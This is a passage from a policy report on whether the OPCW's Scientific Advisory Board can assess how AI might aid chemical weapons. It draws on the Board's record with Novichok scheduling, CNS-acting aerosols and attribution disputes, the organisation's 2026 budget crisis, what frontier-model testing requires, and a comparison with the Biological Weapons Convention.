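A trial in chemistry would need harmless tasks that demand the same skills as the dangerous ones. Chemists who know how weapons programmes have failed would be the best people to choose these tasks. The Scientific Advisory Board has had members from several defence laboratories, who could help design the trial even if another body ran it.

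### Thresholds that combine chemistry and biology

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before such trials are conclusive, so they set capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry applies to models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones.

Aum Shinrikyo needed only known agents for its attacks, and other attackers have needed only chlorine. For chemical weapons, the CB-1 and "High" thresholds are therefore probably more informative than CB-2. Anthropic's judgement in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 does little to reassure a government worried about sarin.

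These thresholds cover both chemical and biological risks, so a model can reach one because of biology alone. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the International AI Safety Report, mentions only biological weapons when it explains why several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025. OpenAI said it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in July 2025 as a precaution, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

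A precaution like this is reasonable when being wrong could kill many people. But the label records a decision about safeguards, and a chemist cannot use it to determine how much the AI would help someone make a chemical weapon. To show that, a company would have to report its chemistry results separately and describe the tasks, the people who attempted them and the tools they had without AI.

### Who can answer which question

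Chemists can answer many of the questions from open knowledge. They can judge whether a proposed molecule is likely to be stable, whether the schedules cover it and whether existing instruments would detect it. They can also work out which production step would be hardest and whether today's automated laboratories can perform it. The Scientific Advisory Board already does this work. It requires no access to an unreleased model, and software engineers could not do it well.

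Other questions require tests on the models, because the chemical literature cannot show whether a particular chatbot gives correct advice about a failed reaction, refuses a disguised request or helps a novice more than a search engine would. The answers can also change when a developer connects the same model to new tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological software and found that they could perform the first steps of using it, which might lower the need for expertise. The paper called for further tests of the agents' ability to design things. An equivalent test in chemistry would require people who can run the agents and chemists who can mark the results. It is uncertain whether the OPCW could get access to the models.

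The likelihood of an attack also depends on who wants to carry one out, what skills and money they have, and whether they would trust an AI system or a commercial laboratory with their plans. AI developers have some evidence of this in their user records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. But a company can observe only its own users and can miss the careful ones. Police and intelligence agencies may know more about particular groups, but they have strong reasons not to share this information with a board that includes scientists from rival governments' defence laboratories.

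## Does scientific advice survive politics at the OPCW?

Some of the governments that nominate scientists for the Scientific Advisory Board accuse one another of using chemical weapons. Critics of the treaty route therefore fear politicisation, where states' interests rather than the evidence shape the advice. This can happen at four points: when officials choose the experts, when they set the question, when the experts reach a finding, and when states decide what to do with it.

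The public record is thinnest on how experts are chosen. A government can leave an awkward scientist off its list of candidates, and the Director-General can pass over one who is on it. Neither is likely to admit it publicly. The published membership is fairly reassuring. According to the OPCW, the Board had members from 25 States Parties in March 2018, so no country dominated it. The four scientists who attended their first session in June 2019 came from Austria, Chile, Iran and Nigeria.

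Empty seats may be a bigger problem than biased appointments. In September 2019, according to the OPCW, Fernando Arias reminded governments that seven seats, more than a quarter of the Board, were open and that new members would not start until January 2020. But none of the disputes below was about who sat on the Board.

### Novichok, from Salisbury to the schedules

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, later published what he said were their structures. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, has pointed out that the Board reviewed his claims in April 2011 and found no confirmation of them.

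On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used one of these agents to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. The Conference recalled in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) that OPCW teams had confirmed the chemical's identity. The chemical was not on any schedule at the time of the attack.

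That spring, Ahmet Üzümcü, the Director-General at the time, announced in OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) that he wanted the Board's advice on chemicals identified or suspected as new nerve agents. The Board was to use the chemicals it had reviewed in 2011, and their close relatives, as a guide. An attack had put the subject on the agenda, so politics influenced the timing of the question. But Üzümcü limited the question to chemistry and did not ask who was to blame.

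The Board answered on 3 July 2018. According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), the Board identified several families of relevant chemicals. It found no established peaceful use for them and almost no technical information about some of them, especially on toxicity. The Board advised the OPCW to train and equip its inspectors, collect reference data and consider whether the schedules should change. It urged governments to share what they knew without helping anyone make the agents.

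Nothing in this advice looks slanted to suit a government, but a state can also influence a finding without pressuring scientists, by keeping data from them. Governments with large defence laboratories probably knew more about these agents than they had published, and the Board could assess only the information available to it. In 2011 that had left it unable to confirm claims about a class of weapon that really existed. An AI company could limit an expert panel's findings in the same way by leaving its test results unpublished.

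Politics was much more visible in what followed. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia followed on 29 November with proposals covering five groups. The Executive Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019. In February it failed to agree on Russia's because members were divided over whether the fifth group, a set of 14 chemicals, met the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the outcome on the three countries' proposal, and Burundi objected to the outcome on Russia's, so both sets of proposals went to the Conference.

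Several governments, including Syria's, then suggested that the Board review the two proposals and work out a compromise. The Secretariat replied that only a State Party can propose a change to the schedules. This legal point also protected the Board, whose members would otherwise have had to defend a diplomatic bargain between Moscow and Washington as science.

The four governments negotiated instead, and the Secretariat took part. OPCW staff briefed diplomats on the chemistry and found that drawings of molecules helped newcomers more than long chemical names did. In September, Russia submitted a modified proposal without the disputed fifth group. The Conference noted in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) that the new version took account of the Director-General's technical evaluation.

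On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). States had never changed the schedules before. No delegation asked to speak, and the delegates applauded (CBW Events, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, 2019). According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia had dropped its objection to the Novichok entry after other states accepted Russia's alternative.

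Member states adopted the Board's advice as half of a trade, nearly 17 months after the Board gave it. Russia still had to give up the group of chemicals whose eligibility was in doubt. Without agreed technical criteria, the easiest compromise would have been to accept everything on both lists.

### Aerosols and the vote of 2021

The Board waited much longer for action on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl. In October 2002 Russian special forces released an aerosol of such chemicals to end an armed siege at a Moscow theatre, and it killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a term its negotiators left vague to reach agreement.

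In April 2003 the Board advised, on scientific grounds, that researchers were unlikely to find safe enough compounds of this kind. In 2008 it warned that drug companies were discovering many new compounds that act very selectively on the nervous system. In OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), it explained that these chemicals are not riot control agents, whose irritant effects soon pass, and that they can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. Nobody can spread an aerosol evenly through a building, people react differently to the same dose, and the police want it to work fast.

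The Board's view was therefore stable for 15 years, even as its membership changed. States, meanwhile, argued about terminology. They used "incapacitants" until Australia proposed the more precise "CNS-acting chemicals" in 2014. Australia, Switzerland and the United States were working on a draft decision by 2019, and the Council recommended one in March 2021.

The Conference adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* on 1 December 2021. Under this decision, spraying such chemicals does not count as a permitted law enforcement purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. The 85 votes in favour far exceeded the required two-thirds of those voting but came from fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members. Fifty-two states had co-sponsored the text (OPCW, 2021).

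Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision went against the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them useful in farming and medicine. He objected more to the decision's legality and scope than to the Board's toxicology.

The winning side had political motives too. The U.S. State Department described the decision as the result of an American-led effort, and partly a direct response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. These motives do not discredit the science, since the Board had first given its warning 18 years before the decision. But they help explain why a consistent scientific view persuaded a majority without changing the main opponents' position.

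In the same decision, the Conference asked the Director-General to have the Board keep reviewing these chemicals and report on them at least at every Review Conference. This was a good use of states' power to decide what the Board is asked, because no later Director-General can quietly drop the subject. States could give the Board a similar standing task on AI.

### What became of other advice

Advice that nobody fights over can still wait a long time.

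| Advice | Date | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayed nervous-system chemicals are unlikely to be safe enough | April 2003 | Majority decision, December 2021 | Over 18 years |
| Add some unscheduled chemicals to the inspectors' database | February 2008 | Council decision, October 2017 | Over 9 years |
| Put education and outreach on a lasting footing | 2014 | Permanent advisory board, 2015 | About a year |
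| Improve the routine verification of industry | June 2015 | Partly under discussion in June 2019 | Open |
| Consider scheduling new nerve agents | July 2018 | Consensus decision, November 2019 | Nearly 17 months |
| Improve the analysis of biological toxins | Group preparing its report, September 2022 | Unanimous Council support, autumn 2026 | About four years |

The quickest success was the permanent advisory board on education and outreach, which had held seven sessions by February 2019. The board has pressed the Secretariat to emphasize the general purpose criterion more in its teaching and public statements. Governments had little to dispute, because none of them loses anything when chemists learn about the treaty.

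The database took much longer. OPCW analysts identify chemicals by comparing their measurements with reference data, and the Board wanted the database to include some unscheduled chemicals, such as riot control agents. On 13 October 2017, the Council agreed to add unscheduled chemicals, the Board's secretary reported in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Sixth Session* (2017). Less than five months later, the attackers in Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on the schedules.

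The working group on verification made proposals that directly affected states and their chemical industries. For example, it proposed that OPCW staff visit national authorities to check that their declarations were accurate and complete. Four years later, an OPCW official told the Board that the staff were still considering how to frame such a proposal. States had discussed some of the group's other ideas at length without agreeing. No one had proposed a response to the Board's 2018 advice on Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes.

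Politics doesn't explain all of this, since some recommendations cost money and others may have been impractical. But states act fairly fast on advice that helps the OPCW to teach or that follows a notorious attack, and slowly on advice that would open their factories or their police to more scrutiny.

The biotoxins group fits the pattern. The European Union paid for its work, and by September 2022 its chair, Crister Åstot, was about to turn from meetings to drafting, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2023). By the time the draft decision on a laboratory network reached the Council in October 2026, toxins had become a current political issue. Britain told the same Council session that Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, and that the network would help with identification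 and attribution, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The Council's unanimity may be less significant than it seems, because Russia may still have had no seat there.

If the pattern holds for AI, states will adopt the working group's proposals on training long before they agree on anything that affects their software companies, unless an attack forces them to agree sooner.

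### Saying who did it

The OPCW's worst quarrels have been over attribution, or establishing who used a chemical weapon. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began with eight posts and a list of 39 incidents. Its coordinator, Santiago Oñate, told the Scientific Advisory Board in 2019 that the team was a technical body and not a court. He also acknowledged that some states disagreed with the 2018 decision.

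That disagreement surfaced over the 2020 budget, which included money for the team, on the same day that states agreed by consensus to add Novichoks to the schedules. Russia and China criticised the budget forcefully, and the United States called for a roll-call vote.

The dispute over Douma, a Syrian town, was more damaging because it came from inside the organisation. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, there in April 2018. Leaked documents then showed that some people who had worked on the case disagreed. By the November Conference, a leaked letter had called the inquiry into question (TribLive, 2019). In January 2023 the attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected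 this.

Russia has also challenged the integrity of the OPCW's investigative procedures in the Skripal case, although it had approved those procedures, according to The Trench. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government has given the OPCW access to sites. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, a UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 places may have been part of the old chemical programme, on top of the 26 that Assad's government declared. These figures support the OPCW's long-standing doubts about Syria's declarations, though they do not show who carried out each attack. Russia's representative still accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence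 and relying on "mock witnesses", and China asked the organisation to keep to its technical role.

By November 2026 the dispute was about Ukraine. Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed a "smear campaign" as "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", TASS reported. He accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

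The Board's advice on chemicals has met less political resistance than attribution has. Its members discuss what a substance does and how to detect it, and a government can accept their answer without admitting to anything. A general assessment of AI would be similar, but a finding against one company's model would be much closer to attribution.

Disputes over blame can also harm unrelated advice. The scientific review for the 2018 Review Conference involved 25 meetings, 30 reports and 276 people from 56 countries. The Conference then ended without an agreed document, largely because of disagreements over Syria and attribution. The chair issued his own report, in which the recommendations had no agreed status. Delegates noted the Board's survey, and some of its proposals appeared in other papers, but states had lost their main chance to endorse them together. The 2023 Review Conference also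 ended without an agreed document, so advocates cannot count on the 2028 meeting to adopt recommendations on AI.

### The fear of losing technology

Many developing countries have a different worry, that a risk assessment will be used to justify more export controls. They see the existing controls as a breach of Article XI of the treaty, which gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. The article also bars members from keeping trade restrictions that conflict with the treaty.

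India and China both raised the issue at the Council in March 2026. According to Mehr News Agency, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Gharibabadi, raised the consequences of sanctions at the OPCW in 2026 and called for a return to "a culture of consensus". A consensus rule would give Iran a veto over assessments it disliked, but the grievance is long-standing and extends beyond any one government's interests.

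Exporting countries reply that the treaty also forbids its members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they use licences to keep that promise. They can also point out that the OPCW pays for research and fellowships, pairs laboratories in different countries, and arranges for unneeded equipment from rich countries to go to poorer ones. Two members of the Scientific Advisory Board help review the research proposals, so the Board works on access as well as risk.

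The Board's record includes two cases in which careful technical work kept a restriction narrow. Before the 2019 schedule change, the Secretariat judged that none of the proposed chemicals had industrial or commercial uses and expected little effect on declarations. The 2021 decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement and doesn't restrict other permitted purposes, so a farmer or a hospital that needs one of Shulgin's 10,000 substances can still buy it.

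AI will be a harder case than Novichok agents, which have no known peaceful use, because software that plans chemical syntheses is useful to drug companies and universities. Restricting it would deprive developing countries of real benefits, and they would have good reason to ask who had written the assessment and who would profit. The Board could reduce this suspicion by assessing benefits alongside risks and by stating when a tool does not need controls. Some suspicion would remain, because exporting governments could still cite the Board's warnings and ignore its reassurances.

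### Testing the safeguards

The OPCW already has some version of the four safeguards people usually propose for protecting expert advice: members serve in a personal capacity, every region has seats, experts publish their disagreements, and they choose some of their own topics.

The Board's advice has probably survived politics better because members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Mohammad Abdollahi, listed by the OPCW as the member from Iran, was a named author when the Board published its advice on riot control agents in a scientific journal in 2018. Iran was one of the two countries whose activities the United States had in mind when it campaigned for the 2021 decision. Journal publication also lets outside chemists check the reasoning, which matters because the Board meets in private.

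Regional balance on the Board makes it harder to dismiss a finding as Western, but it did not prevent the 2021 split. Diplomats vote on instructions from their capitals, and having a compatriot on the Board does not change them. Regional balance probably helps most with governments that have no strong interest in the answer, and many governments may be in that position on AI.

The rules on minority views have been tested less, because the Board usually looks for agreement. In September 2022 the members went through all their recommendations for the coming Review Conference and made sure that everyone accepted them. This approach suits a question such as whether a chemical is a riot control agent, but it suits AI less well, because experts disagree in good faith about how much a chatbot helps a novice, and a government needs to know how wide the disagreement is. Douma, which involved investigators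 and not the Board, is a warning that people who see no accepted way to publish their doubts may leak them, and outsiders can then choose which version to believe.

The Board's freedom to choose its topics has let it take up issues early. It looked at the Novichok claims seven years before the Salisbury poisonings, raised the nervous-system chemicals long before most states wanted to discuss them, and was also early to consider AI. This did not lead to early action, so giving the Board still more freedom over its agenda would probably achieve little.

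All four safeguards apply before the advice leaves the Board, but politics has mostly affected it afterwards. States have delayed recommendations, traded them against one another, adopted them over the objections of the countries they most concerned, or left them in documents that they never agreed on. The Board's evidence is also vulnerable, because governments can withhold information it needs. There is much less sign of political interference in the choice of members or in the findings, though the Board's closed meetings would make it hard to detect.

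A useful reform would therefore focus on the governments more than the scientists. The Council could commit to answering each of the Board's recommendations by a fixed date and giving reasons for any refusal. A state could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to do so publicly.

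## Money, staff, speed and access to AI models

A deadline for responding to the Board's advice would achieve little if the OPCW could not afford to act on that advice. By November 2026 the OPCW was struggling to pay for its existing work. Critics of the treaty route also doubt that it has the staff, speed or access to AI models needed for a serious assessment.

### A quarter of the budget

On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior told the Conference that members had not paid about €20 million for the year, roughly a quarter of the budget, TASS reported. She had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. She said that if the overdue money did not arrive very soon, planned operations would have to stop from 1 January so that the OPCW could meet its financial obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила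 о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*.

The United States probably accounts for most of the gap. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, put the annual budget at €83 million and quoted an email in which Dallafior told staff that the "largest payer" had not paid its full share. She did not name the country, but two other sources said it was the United States, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, said that by October the US had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. If it paid nothing more before the Conference, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall, and other members owed the remaining €6 million or so.

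The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, equal to about five weeks of its normal budget. In October Dallafior warned that less than 65% of the year's dues had arrived and that staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their main work, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (*ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн*).

That same month the Executive Council unanimously supported a revised budget for 2027. CBW Events lists the draft under 7 October, less than seven weeks before Dallafior announced the pause. Member states evidently agree on budgets more readily than they pay their dues. The treaty's penalty for late payment is also slow to take effect. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the total of its contributions for the previous two full years, so a state can withhold most of one year's dues, disrupt the organisation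 and keep its vote.

The press reports do not mention the Scientific Advisory Board, but the shortage of money will probably affect its work. Expert groups need to travel, and travel is among the costs that the shortage threatens, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب*. The December pause also covers training for member states, so it could delay the teaching about AI that the working group recommended.

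Studying AI models also has to compete with more urgent work, and a Director-General who has to choose between that and securing old nerve agents will sensibly choose the nerve agents. In March 2026 Arias called Syria the "most complex and resource intensive file" in the organisation, according to the OPCW. Its staff had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding questions about Syria's declarations and visited only 20 of the more than 100 suspected sites. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned that the halt in American funding put the work of finding and destroying chemical weapons at risk.

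### A small team and a large institute

The OPCW has about 500 staff, most of whom inspect plants, check declarations, analyse samples or keep the organisation running. According to the OPCW, the working group said the Secretariat needed people skilled in data science, software engineering and AI governance to be an "informed user and evaluator" of AI tools. It also needed secure computers, rules for handling data and a clear policy on acceptable use. The new post of AI Advisor is a first step.

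The British government gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. This is more than the OPCW's budget for 2026, although the institute could spend it over several years. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The OPCW could not build anything similar without a large increase in its budget, and its members are not covering its current one.

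But the two bodies would not need to do the same job. The institute tests models for several kinds of danger, including help with hacking, which takes engineers and computing power. The OPCW would need enough people to understand other testers' results, question their methods and work out what the results mean for the treaty.

If the OPCW hired five specialists at a full cost of €150,000 each per year, it would spend €750,000 a year, or 0.9% of its budget. Denmark's voluntary contribution of November 2026, which the OPCW put at more than €800,000, would cover the team for a year. The OPCW could therefore probably afford to start assessing AI, but its budget crisis is a strong reason to think it cannot currently promise to continue.

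The specialists might also be given work other than assessing misuse. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents, which OPCW experts scanned and began to analyse. Someone who knows how to search a large archive with AI would be very useful for that work. The working group also wanted new systems for declarations, training and office work, which could easily occupy five people. If states want the OPCW to assess misuse, they should ask the Director-General to reserve staff time for it.

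Keeping such people may be difficult too. AI companies can pay much more than an international organisation, and the OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years of service. Under that limit, a specialist who arrived in 2027 would have to leave by 2034, taking with them what they had learned about testing models and dealing with developers. A team of 50 could manage such a loss, but it would be a serious problem for a team of five.

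### Twenty-one months

The working group's timetable is the best available evidence on speed.

| Step | Date | Time since the Board's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Board recommends a group on AI | End of May 2024 | None |
| Director-General announces his decision | July 2024 | About 6 weeks |
| Group's mandate begins | 1 January 2025 | 7 months |
| First full meeting | April 2025 | Over 10 months |
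| Last full meeting | September 2025 | Over 15 months |
| Mandate ends | 31 December 2025 | 19 months |
| Date on the report | 3 March 2026 | 21 months |
| Board session due to adopt the report | 5–8 May 2026 | Over 23 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. It reports that a model stays at the top of this index for a median of about seven weeks. About 92 weeks passed between the Board's recommendation and the date on the report. At Epoch's typical pace, the top model would have changed about 13 times. This is only an estimate, because a median does not show how many changes occurred in a particular period, but 92 weeks is so much longer than seven that an exact count would hardly alter the argument.

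The changes went beyond small improvements in test scores. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Arias had already announced the group, but its mandate had not begun. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, between the group's second and third full meetings. Experts who spoke in April or June could not have known how it would perform.

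Nearly half of the 21 months passed before the experts' first full meeting. Part of the delay came from setting the questions. According to the OPCW, Arias told the Council in July 2024 that he would develop them with the Board's chair. He also had to choose the members. Careful preparation is useful because a badly chosen question can waste a year, but the OPCW could avoid repeating some of it by keeping a group in place.

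The Board's own 2024 report reached the Executive Council in about six weeks, and the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first findings in under five months, so a body can advise nearly every government without taking two years. The OPCW's delay comes more from starting a new group for each subject than from the number of states it serves.

### Which findings age

A report that takes 21 months to produce can still be useful if its subject changes slowly. For example, the release of a new AI model does not change a new toxic chemical's legal status, its stability in storage or whether a particular instrument can detect it, though AI may help chemists discover these facts sooner. Advice on how to protect the confidential data in states' declarations should also last for years, even if the software changes.

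Findings about automated laboratories go out of date at a moderate pace, because a company can update its software overnight but still has to buy, install and maintain the robots. The working group found that these laboratories were most common in advanced research settings and expected them to spread as equipment became more modular and easier to operate remotely. A yearly check on what the laboratories can do, who can use them and how providers screen customers would probably catch most important changes.

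Findings about AI models, such as how much a model helps a novice, can go out of date within weeks. Outdated findings are more dangerous when they are reassuring, because governments may keep relying on a report that models cannot do something after a new model can. An outdated warning can also mislead, for example if a developer has fixed the weakness it describes, but it is less likely to leave people unprotected.

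The working group avoided some of this problem because it did not test individual models. But it concentrated on current and near-term uses of AI and left aside more speculative possibilities, which made the report more practical but means its account of the technology will not last as long. The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". It would help readers if each finding about a model's abilities had a date after which it needed a fresh check.

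Slowness is therefore a serious objection to using the OPCW as the main tester of new models, but a minor one to using it for chemistry, law and verification, which change more slowly and make up much of the Board's traditional work.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To test one for chemical risk, assessors need access before its release, so that they can report a problem while the developer can still add safeguards, delay the release or limit who may use the model. Testing after release is still worthwhile for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can restrict it later. If anyone can download the model, it may be too late to restrict it.

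The testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. When a model refuses to answer a question, they learn about its filters but not about its knowledge. That knowledge matters because a determined user may find a way around the filters, and someone who stole the model could remove them. Testers should then repeat the questions with the safeguards on to see what an ordinary user would face. If the two results differ greatly, public safety depends heavily on the filters.

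Both the questions and the answers need secure handling. A collection of correct answers about making a nerve agent would be dangerous whether a person or a model had written it. The testers might work at the developer's offices or on computers disconnected from outside networks, and they would need rules about who may keep the results. A developer would also want to know which OPCW staff could see an unprotected model. An American company might hesitate to show one to experts from China or Russia, and its government might forbid it.

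Finally, experienced chemists have to judge whether the answers are right, because other people can miss a mistake in a fluent answer, or the single detail in a poorly written one that an attacker lacked. Suppose testers ask 200 questions with the safeguards on and off, five times each way because a model's answers vary, which produces 2,000 answers. If two chemists mark every answer independently and spend ten minutes on each, the marking takes about 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. If a new leading model appeared every seven weeks, marking alone would occupy between two and three chemists all year.

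Testers could save time by marking only a sample of answers, or by using software to filter out obviously useless answers. They could also skip models that differ little from earlier ones. Even so, expert chemists would be scarce, and the OPCW could help most by finding them among its Board members and designated laboratories.

Question-and-answer tests do not measure uplift, because that requires a comparison group like the one in the biology trial. But the laboratory work in that trial took longer than a leading model typically keeps its lead. A practical programme would run question tests on each important model and a full trial much less often, perhaps when the question tests show a large improvement in troubleshooting.

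Developers have all the access they need to their own models, and some AI security institutes have obtained access by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. That November the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, hacking and software development, but had no separate section on chemistry.

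No treaty body is known to have regular access of this kind. Neither the OPCW nor the British institute can demand it, and the institute relies on developers' cooperation. The institute's advantages are its engineers, its secure arrangements and its relationships with companies. The OPCW could in principle negotiate access too, but a developer that already works with two national institutes would have little reason to repeat the process with a third body that has few people to run the tests. It would be more realistic for the OPCW to ask to help mark the answers.

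### Ways to add capacity

The working group suggested ways to follow AI after its mandate ended. A standing focus group of the Board would save the most time, because the OPCW would not have to recruit members and write terms of reference whenever the technology changed. It could also be cheap, since its members could meet online, even during a pause in travel. Its main weakness is that Board members have other jobs, so they could interpret evidence but would not have time to produce much of their own.

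A focus group should publish short updates and leave the long surveys to the Review Conference. Twice a year it could list the earlier findings that no longer hold, summarise important new evidence and say where its members disagree. A few pages would be enough. If the OPCW had begun this six months after the Board's recommendation in May 2024, governments would have received three updates before the working group's report. The updates would have been less thorough, and some would probably have contained mistakes, but governments could have corrected their understanding of AI during that time.

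These updates would need results from people who test models. The AI security institutes could provide summaries without revealing dangerous questions or answers. A useful summary would have to include the model version, the test date, the tools the model could use, whether the safeguards were on, who marked the answers and how people performed without AI. It would also have to report chemistry and biology separately. If an institute refused to provide some of this on grounds of secrecy, the focus group should say that it could not check the conclusion, and governments could give that conclusion less weight.

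Borrowed experts could help the OPCW read such summaries. A government or institute would lend someone for a year or two and keep paying their salary, which would suit an organisation short of cash. But only a few countries have experienced testers to spare, and those countries also host or regulate the companies whose models need testing. A borrowed expert may also be reluctant to criticise a future employer. The OPCW could reduce the problem by borrowing from several countries and not assigning experts to assess companies based in their own country.

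Voluntary funding is harder to accept without consequences. The United States, the largest state in arrears, had also made voluntary contributions to the working group on AI. Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero says the country is the largest voluntary contributor for 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 Britain announced another £230,000 for chemical safety and security, laboratory capacity and technical expertise, and £350,000 for the work in Syria.

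Donors usually decide what their money is for. That November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but El Balad reported that these gifts went to specific funds and could not cover the shortfall in the general budget. Together with Denmark's contribution, they would have covered only about an eighth of the missing €20 million, even if the OPCW could have spent them freely. Earmarked money can also go unspent while other work lacks funds. In March 2026 a fund to help Ukraine protect itself against chemical weapons still held €4.8 million of the €8.2 million donors had given.

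Canada (2025) warned the Conference against relying on a few states to pay for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons, as past campaigns had. "We cannot use that model again," its delegation said. The same concern applies to AI, where a donor can also influence an assessment without changing its findings, by paying to study one subject and not another. A government with a large AI industry might be more willing to fund research on how AI helps inspectors than tests of its own companies' models. There is no sign that this happened with the working group, whose supporters included both the United States and China. But Russia could easily dismiss a study of AI misuse that only Britain had paid for.

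A pooled fund would be safer. Several states from different regions could contribute for three or four years at a time, with a limit on each state's share, and the Board could choose the questions. The OPCW would publish the contributions. Developing countries could have a say in the fund's priorities without matching richer countries' contributions.

Voluntary money cannot fully replace the regular budget, because the people who organise the work still need offices, computers and salaries. The Times of Israel reported that the December pause extended to activities partly funded by voluntary contributions. It would be more dependable to pay for a few permanent AI specialists from the regular budget and use the pooled fund for expert meetings, marking and occasional trials. The OPCW would then still have people who could read other bodies' test results if donors lost interest, though even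 those few posts could be at risk if a large member again failed to pay its dues.

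## The comparison with biological weapons governance

The OPCW has staff, inspectors and a board of scientists despite its money troubles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires all three. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, provides for none of them. Nearly 190 states belong to the BWC, most of them also members of the OPCW, and they have to deal with the same AI models. The BWC is therefore the closest available comparison for judging what governments lose without a standing scientific board, although the two treaties differ in too many other ways to isolate the board's effect.

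### A treaty without an organisation

The two bans work in much the same way, since the BWC also relies on a general purpose criterion. It covers any germ or toxin held without a peaceful purpose, including those not yet discovered. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the treaty's meetings, notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts regard it as the key to judging compliance.

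But the BWC has no director-general, executive council or inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a binding protocol on verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Twenty years later, according to SIPRI, the United States still said it would oppose any new attempt that left the old problems unsolved.

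The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so its members rely on confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports about their own laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. Fewer than half of the members sent one in 2021, according to Chatham House's *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?* (2021).

The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which has had three or four posts since states created it in 2006. The OPCW has about 500 staff. The unit organises meetings, helps experts from poorer countries to attend them, publishes documents and collects the yearly reports. It has no mandate to assess science or to judge whether a state is complying.

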